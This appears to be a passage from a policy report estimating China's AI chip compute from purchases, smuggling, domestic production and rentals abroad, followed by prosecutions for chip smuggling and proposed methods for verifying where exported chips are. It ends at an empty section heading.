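ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents by spring 2026, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for about 700,000 of these, ten times as many as Alibaba's chip unit, the next largest supplier. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei became the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, when official exports of Nvidia's H20 stopped.

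Some of the chips counted as made in China contain parts made elsewhere. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Part of China's domestic chip total therefore reflects stockpiling and gaps in the controls on parts.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined compute of 880,000 H100s. That is almost as much compute as all Chinese chipmakers had supplied until then. Nvidia would make about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful. Its new Ascend 950 runs 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of an H100, which began shipping in 2022.

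Memory explains much of the shortfall. HBM is hard to make, because the maker has to stack memory chips and connect them to the processor with thousands of tiny wires, and CXMT had only just begun to produce it in quantity at the start of 2026. Epoch AI breaks Huawei's production for the year down by the source of its memory:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
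| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, which suits processing a user's prompt but not generating the model's answer.

The December 2024 control on HBM has been slow to limit China's AI chip production because Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before it took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its compute output could grow to around a million H100-equivalents a year but stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, because Nvidia's output would grow too.

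The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should gradually become less of a bottleneck for Huawei, and the computing speed it gets from each gigabyte more of one. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much speed from each gigabyte as Huawei does. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much HBM and nine times as much speed per gigabyte. The gap in total compute would shrink from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

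The weakest parts of this estimate are the inputs from inside China. Epoch AI takes CXMT's capacity from the research firm SemiAnalysis and infers the 950PR's memory partly from a photograph that may not be genuine. Rated speed may also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. For work limited by memory bandwidth, however, rated speed understates how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's.

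The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is more pessimistic about Huawei. It expects the company to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, according to figures Feith cites. Even at about 3.4 H100-equivalents per B300, the rating the TPP formula gives, the top of that range is only about 550,000 H100-equivalents. The difference between the estimates matters a lot for forecasting Chinese compute, but it hardly affects the comparison with America, since Huawei makes a few per cent of the American total on either one.

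Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Rented compute

Renting may be China's largest source of compute, and it is the hardest to count. ChinaTalk estimates rented compute at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known and reported clusters abroad, including sites built for Chinese companies in South-East Asia and rented capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, then scaled up the total to allow for clusters nobody has found. The largest uncertainty among the known sites is a cluster that Oracle provides to ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked all four major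 American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

A few large projects can account for a lot of this. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips are being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance to use, at a cost of over $2.5 billion. If they are B200s, they equal about 82,000 H100s, as much compute as Huawei's whole data centre at Horinger.

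Trade records suggest that rental is a big business. The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* carries a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia, more than half of it Blackwell computers and other Nvidia equipment. Much of it went to data centres that serve Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

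Some of the equipment in this trade also went to Megaspeed, and Inspur's other subsidiaries supplied a Malaysian manufacturer that has been shipping expensive servers to China. A chip can therefore count as rented while it is in Johor and as smuggled once someone takes it to Shenzhen, so totals that combine both channels may count some chips twice.

Some chips fit neither description well. As Feith told the Senate, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries appear to have bought Blackwells outright between May 2025, when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and May 2026, when BIS issued its guidance. ChinaTalk's count of remote access includes dedicated clusters that Chinese companies built abroad. These chips stay outside China, but the companies own them, so no cloud provider can cut off their access.

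Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. But by ChinaTalk's figures, the share was already about 36% in spring 2026. The two estimates can't both be right unless they define rented compute differently. The November 2026 rule could also make the 2027 projection out of date if data centres obey it.

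ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One of its readers objected that distance hardly matters and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader has the better argument, because the heavy data traffic during training is between chips in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing can start a run in Johor without noticing a delay of a fraction of a second.

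### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, appeared on 12 November 2026. It uses only model weights that Chinese developers had published, whereas the estimates above all start from chips and money.

A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers. A program generates them from a starting number, called a seed, and splits the work among the chip's processor cores. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement on a chip with a different number of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue recovered some of these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced them.

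Six models released between April and November 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152 cores depending on the version. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

The matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. With so many combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. DePue also checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. For two of the six Chinese models, he reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

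The study identifies the type of chip that generated a model's starting values. It is reasonable to infer that the same type of chip trained the model, since developers rarely have a reason to switch, but the traces don't prove it. Specially configured AMD hardware could leave the same pattern. Unemployment Labs ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The AMD hardware also needs an export licence for China.

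The traces in the published weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek may have used smuggled chips, as The Information reported in December 2025. It described thousands of chips that were dismantled abroad and carried into China. A Chinese developer could also have rented Blackwells from a large foreign data centre, which may well have been legal until November 2026, or used ones owned by a foreign subsidiary.

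The study also adds little to the count of chips. From the size of the models and their training data, DePue estimates that each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months. One of the six models may be a later version of another. Without it, the five remaining runs needed about 6,600 to 9,300 chips in total, or 15,000 to 21,000 H100-equivalents at the B200's rating. That is under 1% of ChinaTalk's total for China. A few thousand good chips are enough to train a leading Chinese model, so a control could keep out most of the compute China wants and still fail to prevent that training. But by DePue's best estimates, each run was large enough to exceed the new rental limit.

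### Adding up the total

The four channels ChinaTalk counted add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), around an eighth of the 20 million that the world's leading chip designers had supplied. Without rented compute, China's share is about 9%. This agrees with Epoch AI's figure of about 10% since 2022, which is based on customs records and Chinese production, though ChinaTalk took some of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

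A ChinaTalk colleague working separately also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute China's AI services and developers need. He estimated that running models takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s in constant use. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this requires about 431,000. Training needs another 128,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are active, because others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing the total of about 558,000 by 20% gave 2.8 million.

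ChinaTalk acknowledges that the result depends heavily on that 20%: 10% would give 5.6 million and 30% would give 1.9 million. The 558,000 also already includes idle chips, so dividing it by the share of chips that are active appears to count the idle ones twice. The work under way at an average moment is 237,000 for running models and about 34,000 for training, and dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure. The match between the two totals is therefore weak support for either.

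A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If officials counted operations on 16-bit numbers, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If they counted 8-bit operations, it equals about half as many H100s.

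The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents. They are all running totals, except for Huawei's output in 2026. The totals run to the end of 2025 for smuggling and to roughly spring 2026 for the rest.

| Channel | Central estimate | Range | Main weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | A100 sales before October 2022 |
| Smuggled, alleged in known cases (Epoch AI) | 282,000 | None given | Two unproven cases supply most of it |
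| Smuggled, all (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Share of smuggling detected |
| Smuggled, all (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | Starts from an earlier rough estimate |
| Made in China (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Rated speed may exceed real speed |
| Rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Cloud companies don't disclose customers |
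| Total from supply (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Smuggled and rented chips may overlap |
| Total from demand (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million | Assumed share of chips in use |
| Huawei's output in 2026 alone (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | Up to 6% of Nvidia's output | Sources of memory |

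## Enforcement records and trials of chip tracking

If the estimates of smuggling are roughly right, large numbers of controlled chips have got past exporters, customs officers and inspectors. Court files and agency statements help show where these checks failed. Prosecutors have to give dates and sums, and sometimes explain how an inspection went wrong. However, an indictment contains only allegations until the defendant pleads guilty or is convicted.

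### Prosecutions

In August 2025 the Justice Department announced the arrest of two Chinese nationals in California and accused them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. TRT World's *US arrest two Chinese nationals over AI chip exports* reports that their company, ALX Solutions, allegedly sent more than 20 shipments to logistics firms in Malaysia and Singapore but received payment from companies in Hong Kong and China. The alleged exports began in October 2022, the same month as the chip controls.

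Four months later, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the authorities arrested two more businessmen. The same day, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, which is unlikely to have helped deterrence.

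The largest case, at $2.5 billion, concerns Supermicro servers. Prosecutors say that a company in South-East Asia ordered the servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks of April and May 2025 (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). A broker pleaded guilty in October 2026. A co-founder of Supermicro pleaded not guilty, with a trial date of 2 November, and a third man is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

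The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes the most recent case. On 1 October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling over $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

| Case | Alleged scheme | Charges | From start to charges | Outcome so far |
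| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 months | Two arrests |
| Supermicro servers | From about October 2023 | March 2026 | About 29 months | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Earthmade | 2023 to 2024 | September 2026 | 33 to 44 months | One arrest |

These gaps are long compared with the life of a chip. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* describes one order in the Earthmade indictment, for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million. In March 2024 an alleged conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If that is true, the official was told of the diversion two and a half years before American prosecutors brought a charge. In that time the servers could have completed ten three-month training runs. Prosecution may deter future smugglers, but in these cases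 it came too late to deny anyone the compute.

How much enforcement deters violations is unclear. The Earthmade defendant faces up to 20 years on the export charge, but actual sentences can be much shorter. Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

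The government has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). It also claims an eighteen-fold increase in fines over the previous administration, but that figure covers all kinds of export cases.

These records don't show how much smuggling goes on, because they leave out smugglers who weren't caught. At the end of 2025, the ALX and Gatekeeper cases suggested a scale of hundreds of millions of dollars. Three months later, a single indictment alleged purchases of $2.5 billion, most or all of them made before 2026. The record probably also over-represents people within reach of American police, because the United States can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority but generally needs another government's help to arrest one. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling, better detection or both.

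### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how slowly the US government can act even after it has found a suspect. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國* summarises a *New York Times* investigation into the company. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the overseas business of a Chinese games and cloud firm. In the year after June 2024, it bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's best chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Renting them to Chinese customers would not necessarily have been illegal. In September 2024, US officials visited a Malaysian subsidiary's data centre and found some of the chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might be going to China but had no firm evidence.

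The Commerce Department had opened its investigation that year. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges in a joint statement in November 2026.

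Commerce can add a company to the Entity List without a conviction, which makes listing quicker than prosecution. But it did not list Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection in Singapore. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that Commerce cited only a risk of diversion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had backed a listing "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of ignoring security warnings that began in autumn 2025.

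Commerce has not explained the delay. A wider freeze on new listings seems a better explanation for most of it than concern that a public listing would alert Megaspeed, which had known of the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents questioned its chief executive. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held off on other candidates, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. The freeze does not explain the four months before October.

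The delay's effect on chip supplies depends partly on how well Nvidia's own ban worked. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and asks whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. UDN reported that Megaspeed had recently placed no new orders. Nvidia's ban binds only Nvidia, while an Entity List entry also binds server makers and distributors. On the same day, Commerce listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that it linked to Megaspeed.

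Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 it had found no Chinese shareholders in the company and no evidence that its chips had gone to China.

### What BIS is able to check

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a small budget and outdated technology make it hard for BIS to carry out even its existing checks. The administration asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would be enough. That amount is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Supermicro network diverted in three weeks, and BIS also has to police many goods besides chips.

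BIS officials inspect foreign premises in "end-use checks", but they often arrive without a reliable list of what should be there. Licence applications and export filings record what a company has received, which may differ from what it has today. Only data centres with "validated" status must keep inventory logs and send BIS a report twice a year.

The inspection in the Supermicro case went worse. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* describes the indictment's allegation that the servers had already gone to China when a Commerce officer came to see them in storage in December 2025, and that the officer saw non-working replicas. Prosecutors allege sham inspections in the Gatekeeper case too. An official record of an inspection is therefore weak evidence that the chips were there.

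Sellers also have less responsibility for chips further along the sales chain. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Neither Nvidia nor a server maker is liable for what happens after a resale unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert chips, but both must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out.

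Some of the weakness came from policy. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. For those 18 months, Malaysia had neither the old rule's cap on chips nor the new rule's licence requirement. The rules on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were also in doubt for a year, until BIS issued guidance in May 2026. That doubt makes prosecution harder, because prosecutors in a criminal export case must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

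The effect may have been large. The reported cost of one ByteDance project in Malaysia, over $2.5 billion, matches the alleged value of all the servers in the Supermicro case. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and said that Commerce had left this route open despite warnings. But no official count shows how many chips moved because of the announcement, and Chinese companies had been renting abroad before it. BIS could have limited the uncertainty with almost no effort by issuing its one clarification a year earlier.

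### Documents, visits and random recalls

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that investigators in the American cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later, and that the chips gave no signal. Several proposals would have officials or companies check on chips after the sale, and some would have the chips transmit information about themselves.

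Avellar and Grunewald assess ten checks that they believe could start within about a year. They grade each by how hard it would be for a state-backed buyer, a shell company or a professional broker to evade it. The grades are their own judgement and do not come from trials.

Tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records is possible now, but it gets a low grade because smugglers can forge the papers. Closer checks on a buyer's ownership get a medium grade. Commercial software already compares company registers with government blacklists and can catch a front company before the sale. However, it depends on the quality of the registers and can't track a chip after it is sold.

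They rate site visits highly, which is hard to reconcile with the December 2025 inspection unless inspectors change their methods. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people who meet them on site and make sure the equipment actually runs. Inspectors would then use serial numbers on labels only as a first screen, and would electronically verify the identity of a sample of working chips. Inspections by live video would cost less, but the footage could be faked. International nuclear inspectors already monitor some sites with tamper-resistant cameras, though video is not routinely used to inspect AI chips.

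Under one of their proposals, BIS would not visit the site but would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a company had diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it had diverted only 1%, BIS would have to request about 300 chips to be equally confident.

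Random recalls look like a modest burden on honest owners. Technicians at an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. But nobody has tried random recalls for export control, and they would need a central register of who owns each chip, which BIS doesn't have. Embassy staff would also have to be able to recognise a replica. If an owner failed to return a chip, BIS would learn of the diversion but not get the chip back.

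### Locating a chip by signal delay

A cheaper method times a chip's reply to a server and uses the speed of light in fibre to limit how far away the chip can be. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, can't answer a Singaporean server over fibre in less than 38 milliseconds. If the answer arrives in five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server.

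A quick reply shows that a chip is near the trusted server, but a slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. Owners can hide where their chips are by delaying the replies, but they can't make distant chips appear to be in Singapore. The check therefore works best if the rules treat a chip that nobody can locate as suspect. Faster private connections could still make a chip seem closer than it is, and anyone who took control of the trusted servers could falsify the measurements.

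Engineers have built a rudimentary version of chip tracking that works on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software on the chip would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, citing the same earlier study, gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Both estimates are tiny compared with the value of the chips.

Timing checks work only once a chip is running and online, so they can't track it through ports and warehouses. The servers in the Supermicro case were supposedly in storage, so nobody would have expected them to respond to a check. A rule requiring owners to connect chips within a set time after delivery could close this gap. Timing checks also do nothing about rented compute, since a check on a chip in Johor will correctly show its location even if the chip is serving a customer in Beijing.

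### A trial over 5G, in simulation

Delays on ordinary networks vary, so the verifier has to set its time limit above the slowest legitimate reply. Every spare millisecond allows a smuggled chip to be about 100 kilometres of fibre away from its declared location. Rajaraman and colleagues try to reduce the variation by putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package. The radio would communicate with a private 5G cell that a licensed carrier runs at each approved site, so the reply would never pass through the owner's computers.

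Researchers simulated 20,000 checks over an ordinary 5G cell and 20,000 over a low-delay type of 5G that some factories use. They set the time limit so that 99.9% of honest replies would pass, then added fibre to imitate a chip in a forbidden country relaying its signal to an approved site.

| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | Low-delay 5G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median honest reply | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
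| Time limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Gap between fastest honest reply and time limit | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Relay that this gap could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length at which every check failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The 3,928-kilometre figure depends on only two unusually fast replies, so the last line is a better comparison. Low-delay 5G rejected 27% of checks at 150 kilometres and 99% at 250. Checks in Malaysia need far less precision, since Johor is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China. The extra precision would matter in Taiwan and northern Vietnam, which are within 300 kilometres of the Chinese mainland, though a short relay across the border might still pass some checks.

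The same simulations showed that automatic punishment can disable honest chips. An earlier design by other engineers, which sent signals over power lines, permanently locked any chip that failed a check. With a 0.1% error rate, an honest chip has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied the permanent lock to their recorded results, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips on the low-delay network.

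They replace the lock with a short "execution lease". The chip gets a new lease each time it passes a check, stops computing when the lease runs out and starts again when it next passes. The verifier flags a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. In the replay, no honest chip stopped for more than one round, while the verifier flagged all 20 chips relayed from 100 kilometres, usually after a few hundred checks.

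For now, the work by Rajaraman and colleagues is good evidence about the timing but weak evidence about a working product. No chip with this radio exists. The simulated cell served one chip with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, whereas a real site could have thousands of chips. The researchers did not simulate the check of the carrier's records meant to expose a fake 5G cell, and they assume that the owner can't tamper with the package. The result also depends on the carrier's settings. With time slots four times as long, a relay of up to 973 kilometres could escape detection.

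### Attestation and renewable licences

Location checks depend on a chip being able to prove its identity. In cryptographic attestation, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a report on its identity and software, and a verifier can check the signature without learning the key. Nvidia's H100 already does this commercially, mainly so that cloud customers can trust machines they don't own.

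Export enforcement requires stronger attestation than commercial use does, because the owner may be the adversary and has physical access to the chip. Ansari notes that the H100's protections do not guard its operation against physical attack. Intel's older protected computing areas, which relied on similar ideas, were breached repeatedly. Attestation also provides little information about large training runs so far, since the versions Ansari reviewed did not cover jobs spread over many chips. He considers the commercial form close to usable, but thinks a form that could withstand attacks by a state is several years of research away.

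A renewable licence would go further by making a chip work only while someone keeps authorising it. In the most detailed design, thousands of small security circuits each control an essential part of the chip. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and if it runs out before a newly signed licence arrives, that part stops. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 once designers add defences against attackers who read secrets from its power use.

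Another design routes all the chip's data through a single guard processor in a sealed case. It would be easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. A milder version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its speed. Intel has sold processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock, but no working prototype of a governance licence for AI chips exists, and the new circuits could not be added to existing chips.

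Chips may not need perfect resistance to tampering. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly try to exploit software flaws, which known methods can address. A state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing that to thousands of chips one at a time would be very expensive. Ansari worries more about a state corrupting the design or the factory, because one hidden flaw would then affect every chip. He would settle for hardware that shows signs of tampering, so that inspectors can detect an attack later.

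### Monitoring for a training cap

A cap on training compute needs checks on what chips do, since their location is irrelevant to it. The simplest check uses bills. A cloud company can estimate a customer's training compute from four numbers:

FLOP = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

Cloud companies already hold most of these numbers, and Ansari considers this the form of monitoring most ready for use. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors verify such totals for large customers, which nobody yet does for export control. The November rule on rentals has since given the idea an immediate use. But the rule limits the capacity available to a customer, so auditors would also need to know how many chips the customer could use at once.

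Bills don't show whether heavy computing is AI training. The software that recognises training in cooperative data centres is 95% accurate, but would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be wrong. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detection based on power alone, which has to distinguish AI training from weather simulation and other scientific work.

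Splitting a job among providers is harder to detect. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Its developers could in theory have split that into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP, each below a threshold set just above that level. To catch this, providers would have to share information about customers, much as banks do to detect fraud. Developers have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case exchanging results only every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the method doesn't yet defeat a cap near the frontier, but it could already help developers get around a low one.

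The most direct solution is a trustworthy operation counter on the chip. H100s already count their operations, but the counters exist for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Under another proposal, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector would rerun short segments to check whether the results match the saved copies. Researchers have described how this could work but do not yet have a version secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

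### Nvidia, its customers and Congress

Nvidia has chosen voluntary tracking. It has developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and reportedly plans to introduce it on Blackwell chips. The software is part of an optional service that helps data-centre operators manage their chips. Rajaraman and colleagues object that the operator installs the reporting program and can disable or remove it. The software could help an honest company find stolen hardware, but a smuggler would not switch it on. Nvidia has also set up an export control committee.

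Making the tools compulsory would raise political and security objections that engineering can't fully answer. A power to switch off chips abroad would give the United States leverage over other countries' hospitals, banks and armies as well as over smugglers. Ansari expects importing states to resist, and thinks this political obstacle is more serious than the technical one. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip is switched off would reduce these states' fears, but nobody has worked out such a design in detail. Anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw in the circuits might also be able to disable chips across the world. Plain location reporting carries less of this risk, though it still reveals to a foreign company or government where a customer keeps its computers.

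The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips for export, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. That wording would allow timing checks over the internet and wouldn't require new circuits or leases. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, but Rajaraman and colleagues still described it as a proposal in the autumn. Even if it becomes law, it will do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install location-checking software.

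## Trade and company data on costs and substitution

Court files cover only the sellers caught breaking export controls. Most sellers comply, and customs data and company accounts should show the sales they lose and the orders that go to other suppliers. Economists look for these effects by comparing the products or firms a control covers with similar ones it does not.

### Exports to China after the controls

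*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines monthly exports from the United States and six other chip-producing economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It covers 32 customs categories: 17 for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and other finished products, and two for wafers. Successive US controls between June 2020 and November 2023 affected five of the equipment categories and 11 of the finished-product categories. The study excludes Entity List measures against particular companies.

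American exports of a controlled product to China may fall because demand for that product is weak everywhere or because Chinese demand for all chip products is weak. Bonnet and colleagues therefore compare the change with changes in exports of the same product to other countries and of uncontrolled chip products to China. They attribute the remaining difference to the controls.

| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
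| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No clear change | −22% |
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The American and Japanese chip figures are only weakly significant. The American fall is 36% under a second method, which looks only at trade that continued. Equipment exports from the six other economies together rose 66%, or about $11.45 billion above their annual average before the controls. The increase took about eight months to become large and was much bigger after the November 2023 round (74%) than after the October 2022 round (28%).

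Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of about 4% would have reduced American chip exports as much as the controls did. The figure is low for something close to a ban because the customs categories are very broad. The processor category includes both AI chips and the controllers in household appliances, so a ban on a few advanced models hardly affects the total. The 32 categories also omit servers, the form in which many AI chips are shipped. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so many never count as American exports. The fall in Taiwan's chip exports may be a better guide to the effect on AI chips, though that data also combines advanced and ordinary chips.

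The equipment result is stronger, but China was building factories at the time and might have bought more tools anyway. When Bonnet and colleagues allow for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products, the 66% increase shrinks to about 37%. The trade categories also don't separate the most advanced machines from older ones that China could still buy legally, so tool imports could have risen sharply even if the ban on the best tools was effective.

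The exporting country can also differ from the seller's home country. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from late 2024, compares the Chinese sales of the three largest American toolmakers with equipment exports from the United States to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, so at most about a third of the tools these firms sold in China in 2024 can have shipped from the United States. Of the three, KLA and Applied Materials were expanding factories in Singapore, and Lam Research had built its largest factory in Malaysia. Some of Singapore's 94% increase is probably American companies selling from there.

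Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid some earlier controls, which applied only to goods leaving the United States. The United States lost manufacturing work because of those controls, but China could still get the tools.

### What American suppliers lost

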